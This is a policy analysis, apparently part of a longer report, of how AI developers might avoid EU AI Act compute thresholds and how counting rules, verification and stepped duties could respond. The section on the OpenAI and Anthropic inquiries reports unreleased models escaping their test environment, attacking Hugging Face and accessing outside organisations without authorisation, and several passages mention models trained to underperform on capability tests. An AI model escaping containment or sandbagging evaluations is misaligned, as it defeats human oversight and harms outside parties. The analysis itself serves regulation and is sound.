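These figures are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the experiments were not designed to measure such savings, and many used models far smaller than this one.

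The method in the last row has the largest effect but would be expensive in a popular product. Suppose the model gives answers of 1,000 tokens, and each token takes two operations per parameter. An ordinary answer then takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and an answer with a hundred times the computation takes 2 × 10¹⁶. At ten million such answers a day, the provider would use 10²⁵ operations every 50 days, more than it used to train the model. But a person planning a cyberattack might need only a few hundred answers and could easily pay for the extra computation.

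Another gap may open when one company modifies another's model. The European Commission considers the modifying company a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then the company mainly has to document its own changes. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that about 15% is enough for a detectable general improvement, and they cite a method that greatly improved some abilities with 1% or less. A company that added 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to someone else's 9 × 10²⁴ model would stay below a third but bring the total to 1.15 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission's FAQ does not explain who, if anyone, would then have the duties for systemic risk.

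### A larger model that never goes on sale

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, never offers it to anyone, and distils it into a student model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations that it sells. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher an "Incognito" model. Customers get much of the teacher's ability, but the developer might have to report only the student's compute. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, so this works only if the teacher does not count as placed there.

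The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" fairly broadly, to include using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The student is a product that the developer could not have made without the teacher, so on this reading the teacher might well be covered.

The developer could reply that making a student counts as development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, so if the teacher never reaches the market, the developer could claim that the exemption covers everything it does with the teacher. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act applies once a company puts an AI system to use internally, which would leave less room for this claim.

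A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. A teacher model would be hard to describe that way once its student models are being sold. But Yew and colleagues point out that the text does not clearly exclude commercial research. They also suggest that firms might move work into exempt research knowing that some of the results will probably end up in their products.

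Even if the law covers the teacher model, an authority has to know that the model exists to enforce it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the duties to any student whose teacher was above the threshold, however little compute the student used. That would remove most of the benefit of keeping the teacher secret, but it would also cover a tiny distilled model that tidies text on a phone.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

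Incidents during model testing made the research exemption a practical issue in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. These incidents were not about compute thresholds, but they raise the same question of how far the Act applies to models that a company has not released.

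Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether this includes a test that reached the real world by accident. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use like that in these tests might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green politician who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty."

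Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. This is a good argument about escaped models, but it would not cover a teacher model that stays inside the company and only produces training data.

The exemption may even cover models that some customers already use. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* suggests the company could probably rely on the exemption if it needed to.

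OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Some lawyers think the exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January, and that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

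The Act gives that theory some support, because providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. But a developer that sells only models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations would normally have no such duty, unless its secret teacher model counted as placed on the market. A ruling against OpenAI or Anthropic on this ground might therefore not settle the legal position of the "Incognito" model.

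### Does less compute mean less capability?

Heim and Koessler consider training compute hard to game. With a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer cannot cut compute without producing a weaker model, but it might be able to change the model's score on a particular benchmark without much effect on what the model can do. They regard better algorithms as natural progress, not circumvention.

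This argument is convincing when a developer shortens a training run it has already designed. But developers can also change their methods a great deal over a year or two. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. They would still count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning uses little compute and many companies do it.

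DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, is the best-known example of how better methods can achieve strong performance with less compute. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the European threshold, and notes that it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. DeepSeek had a more obvious reason to save compute than avoiding regulation, since US export controls limited the chips it could buy, so R1's low compute does not show that DeepSeek was gaming the threshold.

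Counting compute can still help authorities find the leading models, because developers above the threshold can use better methods too. If everyone uses reasoning training and distillation, the models with the most compute should still mostly be the strongest at any given time. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep coming from the largest compute budgets.

Compute is less suitable for marking a fixed level of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about tenfold between the AI Act's adoption in June 2024 and December 2026. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations now would be about as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ in June 2024, but the Act would not presume that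 it posed a systemic risk.

Reasoning training could partly correct this if it grew much larger. When Epoch AI wrote its post, developers were increasing the compute they used for it about tenfold every three to five months. If it came to make up most of total training compute, developers that relied on it would find it harder to stay under the threshold.

### Looking for models at the threshold

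There is no public evidence that any developer has planned a training run to stay under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of training compute might show bunching, as the French headcounts do, but nobody appears to have published a test for it. Pistillo and Villalobos used Epoch AI's database to count about 20 models above 10²⁵ operations and none above 10²⁶ at the end of 2024. These totals cannot show bunching because they don't include the number of models just below each threshold. They also predate both state laws and the European duties, which began to apply in August 2025.

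Even complete data might not be enough to reveal gaming. Suppose that 40 models were trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About two of them would fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ by chance. If gaming doubled that number to four, nobody could be confident that gaming was the cause, since four or more would turn up by chance about one time in seven.

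Errors in the estimates would make the pattern even harder to see. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the Commission accepts a developer's own figure if it is accurate to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates will often be less accurate. A model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations could easily appear in a database at 1.2 × 10²⁵. Many developers publish too little for anyone to estimate their training compute, and they may have reasons unrelated to the threshold, such as keeping their methods from competitors.

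The best-known developers probably have little reason to stay just under the European threshold. The compute used for leading models grew four- or fivefold a year up to 2024, so a company that stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ would probably pass 10²⁵ with its next model anyway, and until then it would sell a weaker product than its rivals. The temptation should be greater for a mid-sized developer. If the chips for a training run cost $7 million, another $1 million or $2 million (an invented figure, but not implausible) for evaluations, security and legal advice would be a noticeable expense. Researchers and journalists also pay less attention to these developers, so the lack of known cases is weakest as evidence about the companies most likely to try it.

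## How training compute is counted and checked

A developer may be able to stay under 10²⁵ operations by leaving some of the work out of the count rather than training less. Besides the final training run, making a large model involves failed experiments, generating data, training helper models and a lot of testing, and experts disagree about how much of this belongs in the total.

The most important counting rules so far are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a narrower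 count, limited mostly to computation that directly changes the model's parameters. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a much broader count that covers the whole project.

| Item | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Generating unpublished synthetic data | Counted, including rejected samples | Not counted | Counted |
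| A model's own attempts during reinforcement learning | Counted under the general rule | Counted | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Usually not counted | Counted |
| Models merged into one | All counted | Shared base counted once, the rest added | Counted, unless free from others |
| Safety training | Counted | Counted | Not counted if it adds no capability |
| Safety testing | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

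### The disputed items

Casper and colleagues would count failed runs because developers train, test and retrain until they are satisfied, so the discarded versions are part of developing the final one. The Commission excludes experiments that contributed only what staff learned from them. If the count is meant to indicate what a model can do, the Commission has the better argument, because a failed run adds nothing to the finished model, and two identical models should not get different totals just because one team had more failed runs.

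Leaving out the teacher is harder to justify, since the student learns from it directly. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, not including the stronger model that helped train it. The Commission's exclusion also helps a developer with an "Incognito" teacher, whose compute adds nothing to the student's count. The exclusion does have a practical reason, which is that one teacher may train twenty students and nobody has a good way to divide its compute among them.

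In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts can take more compute than training on them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues include the attempts in the count because the attempts depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training a different model.

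Merging models creates a risk of overcounting. If a developer combines ten models trained separately with 2 × 10²⁴ operations each, the Commission's total is 2 × 10²⁵, but the result is unlikely to be as capable as one model trained with that much. Erben and colleagues worry that full counting would discourage a useful technique. They would count only the largest model's compute when existing models become parts of a larger network, though they admit that this could let a developer hide compute. If the developer instead keeps the ten models separate and adds a program that sends each question to the most suitable one, Erben and colleagues would not add up the models' compute, because such a combination can rarely do much that its members cannot.

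### One project on both sides of 10²⁵

Suppose a developer trains a model with 80 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the final training run takes

6 × 8 × 10¹⁰ × 1.8 × 10¹³ = 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Another model, with 100 billion parameters, generated 3 trillion of those tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, this took 6 × 10²³ operations, which brings the total to 9.2 × 10²⁴. But the developer kept only a quarter of the generated text. If the rejected text is counted too, generation took 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations and the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵.

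The Commission's rule counts the rejected text, which puts the project over the threshold. Under the narrower rule of Erben and colleagues, the total stays at 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation as something to count, but they think such data resembles any other dataset, since a developer can store it and train other models on it. Casper and colleagues would also add the generator's own training. If that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, their total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ for the same model with the same risks.

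The Commission does not count synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because providers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This exclusion applies regardless of who generated the data, so on a literal reading, the developer in the example could publish its 3 trillion tokens and bring its compute count back to 8.6 × 10²⁴. Its competitors could then use the data too, which might outweigh the benefit of avoiding the duties, but a company that already releases its data would lose nothing.

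The Commission also allows a 30% margin for estimates. A report of 8.6 × 10²⁴ is compatible with a true total of up to 11.2 × 10²⁴, so this developer could leave out the synthetic data and still be within the margin. That would break the rules, because the margin is for items that are hard to measure, not for omitting items the provider knows it should count. But an authority that saw only the total could not tell a deliberate omission from an estimation error.

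### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues wrote their principles partly in response to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The Forum would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. They think this would let developers move much of a project into stages that escape the count. Their alternative has seven parts:

1. Count everything the project spent, so that moving work to another stage does not lower the total.
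2. Leave out open models and data that the developer got free from others. Often nobody knows how much compute went into these, and anyone can use them anyway.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the threshold does not discourage it.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for example when a developer uses another company's model over the internet.
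5. Require an itemised report that an authority can audit, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and cost. Human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap and uses a lot, so a developer could swap one for the other to get under a single limit.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly as methods change.

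The exemption for open resources would create a loophole, because a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest counting the compute used for anything the same developer released within, for example, six months before the project began. They would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they couldn't reset the count by passing a model between subsidiaries and partners. The Commission's guidelines similarly attribute work done on a provider's behalf to that provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. Two companies that cooperate without any agreement would be much harder to catch under either approach.

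The exemption for safety work is more controversial. Suppose a model has been trained with 9.95 × 10²⁴ operations, and training it to refuse requests for help with crimes would take another 1%. That would push the model over the threshold, so the developer could avoid the duties by skipping the extra training. Casper and colleagues would exempt such training if the developer can show that it does not also make the model more capable.

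Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training from the compute count because safety and capability are often hard to separate. Training a model to follow instructions carefully, for instance, may make it both safer and more useful. Developers close to the threshold would also have the strongest reason to describe ordinary training as safety training. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but counts all training that changes the parameters. That seems sensible while safety training remains a small part of the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that one type of fine-tuning on a large Llama 3 model took about 1% of its pre-training compute, so few developers would be close enough to the threshold for counting it to matter.

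### The 10²³ indicator and the duty to notify

The guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, to indicate whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds this figure and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider then has the basic duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission first proposed 10²², as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, but raised the figure because many of the smaller models it had looked at were non-commercial research projects.

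The 10²³ indicator for general-purpose models is easier to depart from than the 10²⁵ figure. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below 10²³ can be. Providers also count compute more narrowly for this indicator, including only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. When they check for systemic risk, they also count compute used for purposes such as generating synthetic data. One model can therefore have two correct totals. If it used 8 × 10²² operations for direct training and 4 × 10²² to generate synthetic data, it would be below the indicator on the narrow count (8 × 10²²) and above it on the broad one (1.2 × 10²³).

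A provider has to estimate its total training compute before the main training run starts. If it expects to exceed 10²⁵, it has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it expects to stay below, it doesn't have to notify but must keep monitoring. The Commission treats everything the same provider later does to a model as part of one lifecycle, so renaming an updated version does not reset the count. A provider that starts at 8 × 10²⁴ and adds 5 × 10²³ every quarter would pass the threshold in the fifth quarter. It might object that the later training shouldn't count because the Act's preamble mentions only work "prior to deployment", but that wording fits badly with models that developers keep training after release.

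These rules do not appear to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the compute figures among the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act and still gives 10²³. (It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them to 18 July 2025.) *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold, but that it had made no commitment by April 2026.

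### Counting towards the one-third rule

The Commission set the limit for modifying someone else's model at a third of the original training compute because training on the same amount of extra data takes more operations on a larger model. A fixed limit would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

Suppose the original model took 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so that the limit is 2.5 × 10²⁴. A company adds 2 × 10²⁴ in spring and another 2 × 10²⁴ in autumn. Each modification is below the limit, but together they come to 53% of the original, which would make the company a provider. The guidelines also count the compute behind weights that a developer reuses, so the new provider's total would be 1.15 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold. The company could therefore have all of those duties or none, depending on whether the two modifications are added together.

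Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission did not say whether the compute used in successive modifications should be added together. The Commission's emphasis on a model's whole lifecycle seems to favour adding it. Otherwise a company could stay under the threshold by splitting a large modification into smaller ones.

If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and cannot reasonably estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²³ for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. In the example, the limit would fall from 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², which is 75 times lower. This protects against companies that claim ignorance, but it also gives them a reason to produce a high estimate, since a higher estimate raises the limit.

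### Checking a declared figure

An authority can compare a developer's count with an estimate based on the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

Suppose a developer used 8,000 H100 chips for 60 days and declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could have done 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the declaration is right only if they ran at 22% of their peak. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60%, so the true figure could be from 8.3 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵. The declared figure is possible but suspiciously low, and the authority would have good reason to ask for the usage logs.

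Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two compute estimates, one based on hardware and one based on parameters and tokens. Among 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach. That test could expose a developer hiding most of its training, but threshold gaming may involve only 10% or 20% of the compute, well within the usual difference between the two estimates.

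The exclusions in the counting rules make checking harder. Hardware records cover all the operations the chips did, but don't show which were for the final model and which were for failed experiments. If the chips did 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the developer could attribute 7 × 10²⁴ to experiments that it need not count. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques for this reason. Requiring an itemised report would at least make the developer name the experiments.

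Providers of general-purpose models must normally document their compute, training time and energy use, and hand over the records on request. Energy use gives another way to estimate compute. But all these records come from the developer, so comparing them reveals careless errors more easily than consistent fraud. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement, so there are fewer records to inspect for an open-source model just below 10²⁵ FLOP.

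Cloud companies that rent out the chips could provide more independent evidence. Their billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long, though this gives only an upper limit on the compute used for training. But a developer could split the work among several cloud companies or use its own data centre. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the authority would often need foreign cooperation. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud company to confirm the figures.

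Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Tens of models are expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so the unit could probably audit only a few in detail, and auditing models declared to be just below the threshold would leave less time for those above it.

### Finding undeclared runs

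To find an undeclared training run, an authority first needs to know who could have done it. It could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks identify theirs to prevent money laundering. It could also locate large groups of chips using company announcements, sales records, electricity use or satellite images.

A European reporting rule for computing clusters would need a much lower size limit than the revoked US executive order, which covered clusters with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster that large reaches 10²⁵ operations in about three days. A cluster with a tenth of the chips takes 29 days, and the order would not have covered it.

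Another approach is to estimate how much compute a model with certain test scores would usually need. A model that does much better than its declared compute suggests would deserve a closer look. But a good distilled model would also do better than its compute suggests, so a high score cannot prove that the declaration is false. A developer could also make its model do badly on the tests.

Chips that log their own training work could provide much stronger evidence, but the technology is not ready and would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments worldwide. For now, employees may be the best source of evidence. They can know that a run took place or that someone removed an item from the count. EU whistleblower law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but employees are less likely to come forward when the company has only chosen the most convenient reading of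 an unclear counting rule, because they may not think it has broken the law.

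## Choosing what a threshold measures and how duties rise above it

Better counting rules stop a developer from leaving operations out of the total, but they don't help if a model just under the threshold is as dangerous as one just over it. To fix that, legislators have to change the threshold or the duties attached to it.

### Measuring effect instead of form

A form-based threshold depends on how a company arranges a process, such as whether an employee signs off on each decision, while an effect-based threshold depends on how much the software changes the outcome. Adding a token reviewer doesn't bring a company below an effect-based threshold, because the people affected still get the same results. The "draws strongly" test from the SCHUFA ruling and Colorado's "materially influences" test are both effect-based.

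Effect-based tests can easily cover too much. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) criticises HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. The bill defined a decision as anything that could materially affect a person's access to services or opportunities such as jobs, or the terms they get. An employer might therefore have needed to write an impact assessment for posting a job advert on social media, where an algorithm affects who sees it, or for using a language model to draft the job description. A court might well have rejected these readings, but employers would have had to decide what to do before any court ruled. Requiring a larger effect would narrow the test, but employers could then argue that their tool's effect is too small, as they could under Colorado's lenient definition of "negligible".

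For AI models, the closest equivalent is a capability threshold, where duties begin once a model can, for example, plan a serious cyberattack. Distillation would not help a developer stay under it, because the authority would test what the student model can do. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there are no standard tests, and that small changes in a prompt can change the results. It is also much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. The developer learns whether the model crosses the threshold only after paying to train it, and could train it to do badly on known tests.

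Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability triggers duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. This is a serious objection, because the public currently learns about such abilities largely from the developers' own research. The objection is weaker if something else, such as compute, triggers the duty to test.

### Requiring every metric or any one of them

Suppose a rule sets limits on two metrics, and a developer whose system exceeds both could get it under one for €50,000 and under the other for €250,000. If the duties apply only to systems over both limits, the developer can avoid them for €50,000. If they apply to systems over either limit, avoiding them costs €300,000. The 2022 chip rule applied only to chips that met both of its conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing only the links between chips.

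A rule that covers systems over either of two limits applies to more systems, including harmless ones, than a rule that covers only systems over both. Suppose that out of 100 systems, 10 are over both limits, 20 are over only the first and 15 are over only the second. The "both" rule covers 10 systems and the "either" rule covers 45. The "either" rule is worthwhile only if enough of the additional 35 are dangerous.

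American lawmakers have limited how many AI models a rule covers by requiring models to meet two conditions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if the compute cost more than $100 million. Lawmakers added the cost condition because the bill would otherwise have covered many ordinary models as computing became cheaper. The condition might also have excluded some leading models, since Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for the cost of 10²⁶ operations was $70 million. The revoked US executive order also set two conditions for computing clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), operators had to report a powerful cluster only if its network speed also exceeded 100 gigabits per second, so they could have avoided reporting by using a slower network.

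The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The protein model ESM3, trained with about 10²⁴ operations, would probably have exceeded it. A separate threshold like this covers small models in a dangerous field without covering every small model. But an authority would struggle to verify how much of the data was biological, and a developer might add enough ordinary text to argue that the data was no longer "primarily" biological.

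Legislators could also add a threshold for the computation a model does in use. *Beyond Training* finds no such threshold in the rules it compares. A rule that applies when a model crosses either this threshold or another could catch a small model that reasons at great length. But the amount of computation depends on what customers ask for, so a provider might not know before release whether the duties apply.

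### A presumption that can fail in both directions

Under the AI Act, a model above the 10²⁵ threshold is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The provider can contest this presumption under Article 52 when it notifies the Commission.

Disproving those capabilities may not be the only way to succeed. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines separately. On that reading, a provider could concede that its model is among the most capable and still argue that it could not cause large-scale harm.

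The Commission can designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, only one of which concerns compute. The others include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A distilled student trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore still face the full duties because it does well on tests or has many customers.

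The Commission can use this power only if it finds that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a model with high-impact capabilities, according to the text of Article 51 in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* relies on this provision, but a protein model could be dangerous in biology without being equivalent to the best general-purpose models, so a court might decide that the provision doesn't cover it.

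Designation also deters cheap manoeuvres less than expensive ones. Take the firm that can avoid €400,000 in duties by spending €50,000 on a redesign. If the authority later designates its system with probability p, the firm has to meet the duties after all, so its expected gain is

(1 − p) × €400,000 − €50,000.

This gain stays positive until p reaches 87.5%, or 37.5% for the firm that has to spend €250,000. A developer that is honestly below the threshold can't be completely sure it will stay free of the duties.

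### Duties that rise in steps

In the €400,000 example, all the duties began at the same threshold. Suppose legislators instead divide them into four steps of €100,000, the first at the old threshold and the others at 1.5, 2 and 3 times that level. The three firms are only a little past the threshold, so each now has to spend €100,000 to comply. The table shows what they gain by redesigning their systems, and adds a version with eight steps of €50,000.

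| Cost of redesign | One step of €400,000 | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | Gains €350,000 | Gains €50,000 | Gains nothing |
| €250,000 | Gains €150,000 | Complies | Complies |
| €600,000 | Complies | Complies | Complies |

With four steps, only one firm still gains by staying below, and it gains a seventh as much as before. But firms further up now have steps of their own to avoid. A firm whose system is at 2.05 times the old threshold could save €100,000 by bringing it below 2 times. An authority would have to watch for bunching in four places, though the incentive at each is much smaller.

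Protection also decreases just above the threshold. The firm with the €600,000 redesign used to carry out all the duties and now carries out a quarter of them. Legislators could compensate by starting the steps lower, for example at half the old threshold, but that would impose duties on systems that used to be exempt.

A smooth schedule would remove the steps but require much better measurement. Suppose the duties cost €4,000 for every 1% by which a system exceeds the threshold, up to €400,000 at twice the threshold. A firm whose system is 5% over would save only €20,000 by getting back under. But a firm whose system is at 1.8 times the threshold, and which therefore owes €320,000, could save €72,000 by understating its figure by 10%. With a single threshold, that misstatement would not have changed the firm's duties. A smooth schedule would hardly work for training compute, because the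 Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

Many duties can't be divided this finely, since half an incident report is of little use. A more practical approach is to add whole duties one at a time, starting with cheap ones such as registration and ending with expensive ones such as outside audits. The EU's figures of 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations work roughly like this, as did the middle band in the 2023 chip rule.

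California's SB 53 has two levels of duties. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), earlier versions set the revenue limit at $100 million, required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Lawmakers dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. Developers now have less reason to avoid the upper level, mainly because its requirements are weaker than in the earlier versions.

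### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of models above such thresholds. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models that developers release. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when training runs within a factor of ten of the largest took most of the compute. The table shows their median forecast for the total number of models covered at the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

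| End of year | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When applied to 2020 to 2023, the same method produced ranges that contained the actual counts. The forecast covers models worldwide, so some will never be sold in the EU. It leaves out companies that modify other developers' models and may become providers themselves.

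The latest detailed public count, from Epoch AI, runs to mid-2025 and lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations. That is about halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 (23) and the end of 2025 (45). Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10²⁶, and one of those is speculative. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached 10²⁵. It had to estimate many figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold.

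The count is too old to test the forecast for 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. That is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

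### Moving the threshold

One response to the growing number of covered models is to tie the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning find that a rule applied to every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with little change from year to year. In mid-2025 the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵. Six of the 25 models on the list with a compute estimate were above that.

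A relative threshold keeps the authority's workload manageable but is harder for developers to predict. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be covered while Grok-3 was the largest model, but a similar one, though no safer, would be exempt after a rival announced a run of 2 × 10²⁷. The company with the largest model could also keep the threshold low for everyone else by keeping that model secret. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for, say, three months at a time, which would help a little, though developers often plan training runs further ahead than that.

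Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every nine months, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would fall after m months to

10²⁵ / 2^(m/9).

After three years the threshold would be about 6 × 10²³. Using effective compute therefore lowers the threshold over time, which makes sense if the aim is to cover every model past a fixed level of danger. Tying the threshold to the largest model raises it, which makes sense if the aim is to watch for new abilities at the frontier. There is not yet an agreed way to calculate effective compute.

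Most laws rely on officials or legislators to adjust the threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the article gives no formula for doing so. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

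When regulators can change a threshold quickly, it is riskier to design a product around the current figure, as Nvidia found when the H20 suddenly needed a licence. Planning also becomes harder for developers who are not trying to game the threshold. A fixed review date is a reasonable compromise, since developers know when the figure might change. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules if the law set a clear interval.

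### Thresholds on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the duties depend on the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Distilling a model, splitting a training run or keeping a teacher model secret would not help the company avoid the duties, because the law would cover all its work. They note that OpenAI's o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to update the threshold less often.

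The main drawback of such a law is that it misses dangerous models from small companies. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

A company can also game a spending threshold by, for example, classifying some research as ordinary product work. The sample wording applies to an "individual or entity", so a corporate group could try to divide $1.2 billion of research equally between two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention covering closely related companies together, and the final wording would need to include this.

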